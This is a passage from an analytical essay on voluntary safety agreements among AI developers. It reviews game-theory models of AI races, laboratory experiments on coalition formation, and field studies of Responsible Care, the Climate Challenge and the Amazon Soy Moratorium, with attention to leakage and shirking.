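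Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 percent. A racing firm then accepts another month of delay for a hazard reduction of 1.7 percent instead of 8.3 percent, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Gan does not report how rivals would respond to one firm's restraint here. If they did not respond at all, the same averaging would put the risk at about 18.5 percent. The lone firm would still achieve only roughly 30 percent of the reduction possible under a common rule, though that reduction is much smaller than when the starting risk is higher.

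### Publishing everything, or auditing everyone

Gan's firms would slow down without any limit on their research if they all published every finding about capabilities immediately. Each would then have the same technology, so no firm could win the prize by moving faster. Each firm's research would also make all three firms' models more dangerous, so a firm would bear the full hazard of its own work instead of a third. Gan shows that the firms would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Full publication would lower the risk from 75 to 6 percent, and removing the advantage of a head start without sharing the technology would lower it to 12 percent.

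The result depends on firms publishing all their research promptly. A firm that published late would have a head start until it did, and a firm that kept some research private could use it to get ahead. Gan adds that foreign rivals would read the findings too. If only Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to publish, Elm could use all their findings and publish nothing in return.

The White House Accord of 2026 asks its signatories for safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, though audits could lower the risk by getting firms to put more effort into safety. If every firm had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, racing firms would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, taking the computing power from customers. Risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, whereas a common rule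 on pace with the same safety share would bring it to 4 percent.

Gan also considers audits that make safety research 25 percent more productive. Risk would fall to 63 percent if the firms kept to their old speed, but they would again speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent. This response comes from the signatories themselves, who have promised nothing about speed, so it is neither leakage nor shirking. An auditor could find every firm in full compliance even though the faster pace had erased about a quarter of the possible benefit. The model assumes the improvement in safety research, so it cannot show whether real audits would achieve it.

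### A leader that waits for its rival

Firms in Gan's model choose their speed once, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the capability level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk may grow as the leading firm moves further above it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

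The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single number, the effective hazard. In the right-hand column, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| What the firms can settle into | Effective hazard | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, but not lasting joint restraint | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
| Either racing or restraint | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 |
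| Restraint, but not permanent racing | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 |

Here, a leader shows restraint by letting its rival catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety knowledge does. The follower races at full speed until it catches up, but it would have done so without the leader's pause. The pause therefore causes no leakage, even though the leader loses its whole advantage.

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two firms that are level would each earn about 0.40 by keeping pace with safety and 0.345 by racing, measured against their current profits, so both would prefer restraint. But if the follower will keep racing after it catches up, the leader would earn 0.340 by waiting and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races. If the leader expects the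 follower to stop racing once they are level, waiting becomes worthwhile.

Above the upper limit, a leader whose capabilities start level with safety knowledge gains by slowing down for a while, whether or not its rival ever does. But even when the hazard is high, a leader already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle may prefer to keep racing and stay ahead, because its existing models would remain dangerous throughout a pause and safety would take a long time to catch up. A leader that is closer may stop immediately or race for a short time first.

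Pausing is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster, when the danger is greater or when firms care more about future profits. Secrecy makes it harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see each other's models only after a delay. If g is one half and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Pausing can survive any delay if the danger is high enough, but when the danger is moderate it survives only if the delay is short enough.

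Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. Amodei's proposal for such evaluators, though a conduct commitment, might therefore also help firms keep a promise about pace. It would do little to reassure them about an outsider that refused to let evaluators in.

### A follower that depends on the leader

A follower may also slow down because it has less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a following one. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If the leader stops, diffusion adds less each month as the gap narrows, so the follower slows down. This negative leakage can occur even if the follower does not care about safety.

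If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up with a halted leader is

catch-up time = months behind × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the progress that the follower gets from diffusion divided by the progress it gets from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader catches up in six months. If diffusion and its own research contribute equally, it takes about eight months, and if diffusion contributes four times as much, it takes about twelve.

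Gan uses a more detailed version of the model, in which computing power grows, and finds that the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan calculates this figure by assuming that the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, rather than measuring it. In the simpler version, with the catch-up time still at twelve months, a four-month lag gives 94 percent and an eight-month lag gives 58 percent. A later section discusses measuring how much real developers learn from one another.

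A pause by the leader alone looks far better in this two-country race than restraint by one firm does in Gan's three-firm race. The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race, 29 percent when the leader alone pauses for twelve months, and 27 percent when both pause. The leader's pause is so effective partly because its rival starts behind and depends on the leader. Gan also assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because that country can then protect the rest of the world. Under this assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7 percent. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff period, the same pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

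The leader can also lose its advantage by going too slowly for too long. Gan calculates that it stays ahead if it keeps devoting at least 0.86 percent of its computing power to capability research. If it devotes only 0.5 percent to capability research and a quarter to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Rules that slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period reduce the risk from its own AI but raise the total risk for the world, because the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems. Leakage, measured in risk, then exceeds 100 percent, even though the follower works no harder than before.

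If both countries pause, chips keep accumulating, so each has less and less time to react if the other cheats. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years of pausing it would need only 5.7. The 12-month figure applies to a follower with much weaker research of its own, which may describe Elm but would not describe Cedar. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. In Gan's example, each country will pay for monitoring only up to the value it places on cooperation, and the agreement can last just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

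### Crowded races

Adding competitors generally makes these races more dangerous. In Gan's three-firm model, removing one firm lowers the research share from 50 to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Adding a fourth firm raises the research share to 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each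 expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

This also explains why a firm might ignore an agreement it would have liked everyone to sign. But in the same model, partial agreements can still help. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convince the others that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. Gan's model gives the same result in some cases and the opposite in others, depending on the prize and the number of firms, so the direction of the response remains unsettled in economic theory.

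The effect of freeing resources for outsiders is also uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. If a pause by the leaders made chips cheaper, Elm might therefore move faster without necessarily becoming more dangerous.

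### Promises backed by penalties

All the responses described so far come from firms that have made no promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which firms can promise one another to be careful, and only those that break their promise are penalised. It simulates 100 developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that do best. Careful developers bear extra costs and work more slowly, but careless ones may lose everything in a disaster.

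If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the model's result depends on the chance of disaster. Above 78 percent, developers choose to be careful without any agreement. Below 33 percent, the group as a whole does better by taking the risk. Between those levels, each developer is tempted to be careless, although all would be better off if everyone took care.

Penalties for broken promises help in this middle range. When the risk is in the lower part of the range, the most successful developers promise to be careful and keep their word if the other developer also promises, but are careless if it refuses. They also punish a partner that breaks its promise by slowing its work. When the risk is higher, developers who are careful without promising anything become the most common. Han and colleagues find that penalties are essential to the result, and that when punishing a cheat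 harms the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise to be careful and then break their word. They get similar results when an outside institution imposes the penalties.

The developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty, but it has no careful rival to exploit. Its refusal means that neither developer reduces its risky activity, so there is no reduction to leak, much as when an agreement with a minimum participation rule attracts too few members. This threat makes sense between two equal competitors, but much less between Alder and Elm. If Alder stopped testing its models because Elm would not test its own, it would give up a large improvement in safety to put pressure on a firm with 2 percent of the industry's computing power.

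## Laboratory experiments on joining, staying out and falling behind

In the simulations by Han and colleagues, developers often took care only if their rival had promised to do the same. Economists can test whether real people behave this way by giving volunteers a simplified version of the problem and paying them according to their choices. In most of these experiments, people can form an agreement or stay outside it. In a recent one, they compete in a race modelled on AI development, with no agreement to join.

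### Refusing to carry a free-rider

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put 88 people into groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or put into a shared fund. In one version of the game, each point in the fund earned 0.4 points for each of the four players. Contributing a point therefore left the contributor 0.6 points worse off but the group as a whole 0.6 points better off.

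Before contributing, players could volunteer for an agreement that required its members to contribute all 20 points and split a 2-point fee. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered and then voted, and a single vote against stopped the agreement. Players who had not volunteered could contribute any amount.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns by paying in nothing |
|---|---|---|
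| 0 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

If players cared only about their own points, three of the four would form an agreement. The fourth would earn 44 points by staying out and 31.5 by joining, while the other three would each earn 23.3, more than the 20 they would get with no agreement. In another version, each point in the fund earned everyone 0.65 points, so as few as two members could gain from an agreement.

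|  | 0.4 points | 0.65 points |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted members | 3 | 2 |
| Average members in agreements that formed | 3.82 | 3.49 |
| Attempts that led to an agreement | 43 percent | 61 percent |
| Agreements that included all four players | 83 percent | 68 percent |
| Accepted when the predicted number volunteered | 23 percent | 38 percent |
| Accepted when all four volunteered | 69 percent | 91 percent |

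Agreements were therefore larger than predicted, but often failed to form. When three players volunteered in the 0.4-point version, they turned the agreement down 77 percent of the time, although it would have earned each of them 3.3 points more. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to fairness, since the outsider would have earned almost twice as much as the members. On average, the volunteers put the chance that all four players would volunteer at 65 percent, so they had not simply misjudged how many others would come forward.

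The refusals could have happened even if most players accepted free-riders, because one vote could stop an agreement. Three players who each accepted 61 percent of the time, independently of one another, would approve only 23 percent of agreements. Players could also gain from refusing, since the groups stayed together and the fourth player might later give in. Companies that expect to negotiate again have the same reason to refuse.

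Most of these groups acted as if a rule required everyone to sign, although economic theory suggests that members would be tempted to waive such a rule. If AI developers acted the same way, Alder and Birch might reject an agreement that left Cedar outside, even if it would benefit them both. They might mind less if Elm stayed outside, since it is too small to gain much at their expense, but the experiment can't confirm this because all four players were equal.

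Having the option of an agreement more than doubled average contributions in the 0.4-point version, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. In the 0.65-point version they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When players in that version failed to agree, they contributed 8.5 points, less than the 12.4 in groups that never had the option. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it suggests that a failed negotiation could leave people less cooperative than if they had never negotiated.

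### Lighter duties and self-written terms

Organisers might attract more members by asking less of each one. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each unit a student contributed was worth 10 tokens to everyone in the group, and the student's total cost in tokens was the square of the number of units they contributed. A selfish student would contribute 5 units, while the group would earn most if everyone contributed 50.

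Under the strict rule, each member had to contribute the amount that was best for the members as a group. This was 5 units for every student in the agreement, so three members would give 15 units each. The light rule required half as much. Under another rule, each member proposed a minimum contribution after learning how many had joined, and the lowest proposal bound them all.

| Rule | Predicted members | Average members | Average contribution per student |
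|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement available | – | – | 12.3 |
| Strict duties | 3 | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Light duties | 6 | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Members set the minimum | 3, though other sizes are possible | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part and set the minimum | – | 10 | 22.1 |

Halving the duties did not attract more members, and it reduced contributions below the level seen with no agreement. One reason is that the rule fixed exactly what members gave. Three members under the lighter rule gave 7.5 units each, while students averaged 12.3 without an agreement. A real agreement would normally let members exceed the minimum, so the drop is partly a result of the experiment's design. The failure to attract members is more important, because looser rules are commonly expected to bring more firms in.

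Groups contributed no more in total under the strict rule than with no agreement, and the averages contain a possible sign of leakage. Under the strict rule, groups contributed about 121 units a round, of which members must have supplied at least 61. That leaves at most about 9 units for each outsider, compared with the 12.3 each student gave when no agreement was available. Outsiders may have given less because members had committed to contribute, which would be leakage. Or the less generous students may have stayed out, and they would have given little anyway. The averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

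Letting members set their own terms increased membership to about five. On average, these members contributed 83 percent of what would have been best for them jointly, although larger groups set less ambitious minimums for their size. Students were less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that people join more readily when they can see how many others have joined before deciding how much to promise. An AI agreement could copy this by recruiting companies before deciding its requirements, but the least willing member would then set the standard for everyone.

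Even so, average contributions were higher when all ten students had to take part. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, also conclude that voluntary agreements achieve less than compulsory ones, because members promise less as more of them join. Changing how members vote does not seem to remove this trade-off between membership and promises. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity with simple and larger majorities, and reports that the number of people who joined and the amount they promised differed between the rules, but the group's overall welfare did not differ significantly.

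### When members can break their word

The rules of both experiments forced members to contribute. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version in which members could contribute less than required, but a punishment made doing so unprofitable. Players took longer to learn the game, but the results were otherwise similar. That version still guaranteed the punishment, which few voluntary agreements can do.

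In 2008, McEvoy and three co-authors tested a weaker arrangement, in which members could break their promises but could pay an outside enforcer to prevent this. According to a summary by Dannenberg and colleagues, contributions fell when members had to pay for the enforcement, contrary to the theory being tested. People may be less willing to pay for audits than the firms in McEvoy and Stranlund's model are.

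Dannenberg and colleagues mention another possible safeguard, in which each member pays a deposit and gets it back only after keeping its promise. They did not test it. An AI company could in principle pay such a deposit, though someone would have to judge whether it had carried out a safety test properly.

Burger and Kolstad's 2009 experiment let people contribute either everything or nothing, so it could not show whether members would accept a weaker promise to get a larger group. Dannenberg and Gallier survey the wider research in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* and find that people tend to cooperate more under rules they chose than under rules imposed on them. However, a significant share of players never get their chosen rules into force, and these players often do badly. Dannenberg and Gallier therefore do not conclude that letting people choose their rules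 is better than imposing them.

### A race between two players

The players in these experiments decided how much to contribute, but they were not trying to beat one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a race between pairs of people recruited online, each playing a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a little more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from then on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

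A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this "setback" was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Suppose the maximum is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose safe, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even with a 10 percent risk of losing everything. If both always choose unsafe, they tie again but can expect about 7 points each.

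In the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose safe, so unsafe play did not harm the pair as a whole.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a person's general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. The rate was 64 percent in a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added after seeing how the first participants behaved.

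### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Exploratory findings like these are less reliable than confirmed predictions, because a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

Most clearly, players tended to copy their rival. If a player had just chosen safe and the gap between the two players was average, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 65 percent. In another analysis, which allowed each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the factor was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs instead of reactions to the rival's last move.

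The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by a factor of about 1.3. This effect was barely significant in the full analysis, which accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048), and not significant in the analysis without them (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe while their rival chose safe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose unsafe again.

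Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players using four simple strategies. Always playing unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start safe and then copy. The simulation came closest to the participants' behaviour when it included a lot of random choice.

These results give modest support to the idea that a trailing firm will take more risks to catch up. But the game gave players who were behind unusually little reason to be cautious, because a player who lost the race could not suffer a setback. In reality, Elm could cause a serious accident even in last place. Elm would also find it much harder to catch up than these players did, since they started level and one unsafe move gained only half a step on a rival who played safe.

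The copying pattern suggests that leakage could be negative if Elm copied a more careful Alder. But the players in the experiment saw every move their rival made, while AI companies may learn about each other's safety practices late or not at all. The players were also individuals competing for a few pounds, without the investors, lawyers and customers who influence a company's decisions.

The game also left out the incentive to free-ride on another player's caution, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players could not sign or refuse a commitment, so the experiment could not measure whether an agreement changes what outsiders do. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later versions. To measure leakage, those versions would need to compare outsiders' choices with those of similar players in races where no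 agreement was available.

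## Field studies of voluntary agreements in chemicals, electricity, soy and DNA synthesis

Experimenters can run a game with and without an agreement, but researchers who study a real agreement cannot observe how the industry would have behaved without it. They therefore need a comparison group, and they usually choose the firms that stayed outside. This is a reasonable way to detect shirking but a poor way to detect leakage, because leakage would change the behaviour of those outside firms.

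The invented AI industry shows how large the error can be. The three signatories went from 200 units of risky activity to 100, while the five smaller firms went from 40 to 90. A researcher who assumed that the signatories would otherwise have grown as fast as the smaller firms, by a factor of 2.25, would expect them to reach 450 units and credit the agreement with a cut of 350. The real cut was 100. The smaller firms' faster natural growth would have produced an estimate of 200 even without leakage, and leakage adds the other 150. The agreement therefore looks more effective the more activity it pushes outside. If outsiders instead improve because of the agreement, which is negative leakage, the comparison makes the members' cut look smaller than it is.

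### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The main trade association for US chemical companies, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore do little on its own to improve its reputation.

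The association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results firms had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without setting an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, no outside check was required, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

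About 180 firms belonged, which together made most of the industry's output. King and Lenox followed roughly 1,500 firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Only about a tenth of these firms were members, but those members owned about a third of the facilities. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic emissions that US factories have had to report since 1987. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

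Members tended to be larger and their business tended to depend more on chemicals. They were also better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students whether they recognised each company's name or brands. These traits fit Olson's argument that those with the largest stake in a shared benefit will provide it. But members also polluted more than similar firms and were more likely to work in the more polluting parts of the industry.

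Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, distinguishes free-riders from shirkers. The free-riders, mostly small firms or firms that made few chemicals, did not join. The shirkers, which he calls laggards, did join. They tended to be dirty firms, and may have joined because membership would help them defend themselves in court after an accident. Lenox suspects that the small firms' absence mattered little, since the public was not watching them. The laggards were a more serious problem because they had the programme's endorsement.

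After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, measured relative to other firms in their line of business. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox ran a stricter test that removed fixed differences between firms, but that test used little data because it depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results give no sign that Responsible Care improved its members' performance, though they do not establish that it did harm.

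### Did the programme improve the firms outside it?

King and Lenox also found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace. They suggest that the programme may have led to more improvement among non-members than members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to them. If so, this was negative leakage on a large scale, and comparing members with non-members would hide the programme's main benefit.

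The timing is weak evidence for that, however. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and regulators later required chemical plants to match the pollution controls of the cleanest plants of their kind. The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members might have cut theirs just as quickly without Responsible Care. There was no unaffected group of chemical firms for comparison.

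Leakage in the usual direction is just as hard to rule out. A member could have reduced its emissions by sending its waste to a less careful company. King and Lenox named this as a question for later research and could not answer it with their data on each facility's emissions.

### Correcting for which firms joined

Firms that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect how much they pollute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, 2013) tried to correct for this, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for pressures that would push a plant's owner to join Responsible Care without directly affecting the plant.

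Suppose local officials force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it must do some of the work anyway, so Dow is more likely to join. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed how much that plant pollutes. If plants that enter this way go on to pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the likely cause. This reasoning assumes that Dow's engineers don't learn something in New Jersey that they also use in Louisiana. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes statistical checks on this assumption.

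The earlier version shows how much the correction matters. Members' toxic air pollution per worker fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. But once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger allowed for which firms had joined, they found no average reduction from membership, and some of their calculations pointed to an increase of 7 to 9 percent.

The published study covers more plants and found a worse result. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. Membership may have had this effect because it relieved firms of pressure from regulators and campaigners, but the estimate cannot show what happened inside the companies.

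The size of this effect depends on the method, so the lack of any improvement, which appears in all three analyses, deserves more weight. This looks like shirking, with no improvement for leakage to offset.

### What the members were paying for

Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data to compare two explanations for why firms kept the programme going if it did not reduce pollution. Firms might join for a benefit that only members receive, or to sustain an institution that helps the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second explanation.

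This resembles Dawson and Segerson's model, in which members stay because the agreement might collapse without them. The benefit here seems to have been reputation. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. Non-members could therefore free-ride on the industry's better image even though the air was no cleaner. Elm could benefit in the same way from an AI accord that calmed the public without making any model safer.

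The codes covered accidents as well as pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used a similar method and concluded that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. Firms may have kept the promises that also protected themselves, since an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. AI developers might likewise take more care to prevent theft of their models than harm to others.

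According to King, the association responded to his and Lenox's findings on Responsible Care by adding outside verification and a way to discipline firms that failed it. He reports later signs of improvement, though he is partly describing the influence of his own work. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates the requirement for all members to obtain independent certification to 2005. The poor results on pollution therefore come from an earlier version of the programme, in which companies assessed their own compliance.

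King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which one detailed study judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and it could report a bad plant to a federal regulator with the power to shut it down. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete hard, and no regulator backs the 2026 accord.

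### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up the Climate Challenge in 1994 to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The industry's trade association said openly that it hoped to show that legislation was unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment and reported on it every year, but faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time. By 2000, utilities had signed 124 agreements, covering about 60 percent of the electricity US utilities generated.

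Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities that could join a voluntary agreement. The 62 early joiners helped negotiate its rules and signed it at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never joined.

Early joiners faced more political pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more prominent in their markets and had already invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in them than both the early joiners and the utilities that stayed out.

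Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all. They then tested whether those likelihoods were associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000.

|  | Utilities | Emissions rate compared with non-participants | Standard error | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 | Yes |
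| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | 0.223 | No |
| All participants | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 | No |

Early joiners did better than non-participants, but late joiners did not, and the programme as a whole made no detectable difference. It is unclear how much better the early joiners did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put their relative reduction at 14.1 percent, but in their worked example a typical utility falls from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or about 70 percent. They also modelled the level of each utility's emissions rather than the change from its own starting point, so some of the gap may have existed before the programme. The estimate for late joiners is based on 21 companies and is too imprecise to rule out either an improvement or a deterioration.

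Even so, the pattern suggests how an agreement can gain members who contribute little. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined the Climate Challenge. Such pressure gives a free-rider a reason to sign, but no reason to do more. By October 1996, the Department of Energy was already announcing that participants had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally. A utility that joined after that could reasonably expect nobody to notice whether it contributed.

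Critics of AI companies should therefore be careful about judging progress by the number of signatures. If campaigners shame Elm into joining, coverage rises, but Elm may only have gone from free-rider to shirker. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early members may tolerate a half-hearted member rather than see the agreement fall apart, because they have more to lose if it does.

The study could not have detected leakage. It measured emissions per unit of electricity each utility generated, so a participant could lower its figure by closing a coal plant and buying the same power from a non-participant. The non-participant's figure would rise, and the resulting gap between the two would make the programme appear more effective.

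### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Under a voluntary agreement that began in 2006, traders refused to buy Brazilian soy grown on recently cleared Amazon rainforest. The cut-off date later moved, and the Nelson Institute at the University of Wisconsin describes the rule as covering land deforested after 2008. The farmers who cleared the land didn't sign the agreement, but they needed buyers. The signatories made about 90 percent of soy purchases in the region, according to the Good News Network.

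The traders could also use satellites to check for soy on newly cleared land. The monitoring covered every municipality with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which together held 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season (Rausch, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*). The inspectors examined clearings larger than 25 hectares, so a farmer who cleared a smaller patch might escape notice.

Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015) reports a study led by Holly Gibbs, which found that before the moratorium 30 percent of new soy fields came from clearing forest, compared with only about 1 percent afterwards. The area under soy still more than doubled, because farmers planted on already cleared land. This is strong evidence that farmers complied, but it does not show how much forest the moratorium saved. The soy figures would be the same if soy took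 over old pasture and ranchers cleared new forest for their cattle.

### Isolating the effect on forests

Brazil's government was tightening its own rules against deforestation around the same time. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) uses triple differences to separate the moratorium's effect from that of the government's rules. This method compares the period before the moratorium with the period after it, land suitable for soy with land that is not, and the Amazon rainforest with the neighbouring Cerrado, a woody grassland where the moratorium did not apply. The following figures are invented and give the percentage of forest cleared each year.

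|  | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, suitable for soy | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Amazon, unsuitable for soy | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Cerrado, suitable for soy | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Cerrado, unsuitable for soy | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

In the Amazon, clearing fell by 0.7 points more on land that suited soy than on land that didn't. Government rules against deforestation applied to both kinds of land, so they cannot easily explain that gap. Anything that made soy less attractive everywhere, such as a lower price, would also have shown up in the Cerrado, where the gap was only 0.1 points. The remaining 0.6 points are the estimated effect of the moratorium.

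With the real data, Heilmayr and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.66 ± 0.32 percentage points, or about 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of avoided deforestation over ten years. Mongabay's *Soy moratorium averted New Jersey-size loss of Amazon rainforest* (2020) gives the same result as a 35 percent reduction compared with what would otherwise have happened. Heilmayr and colleagues add that the moratorium depended on public property registers and government monitoring of deforestation.

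This design is much better than a comparison of members with non-members, but leakage can still distort its estimate. Suppose the moratorium drove some soy farmers into the Cerrado, so that clearing on suitable land there stayed at 1.2 percent instead of falling to 1.0. The same arithmetic would then give an effect of 0.8 points instead of 0.6, even though the moratorium would have saved less forest overall.

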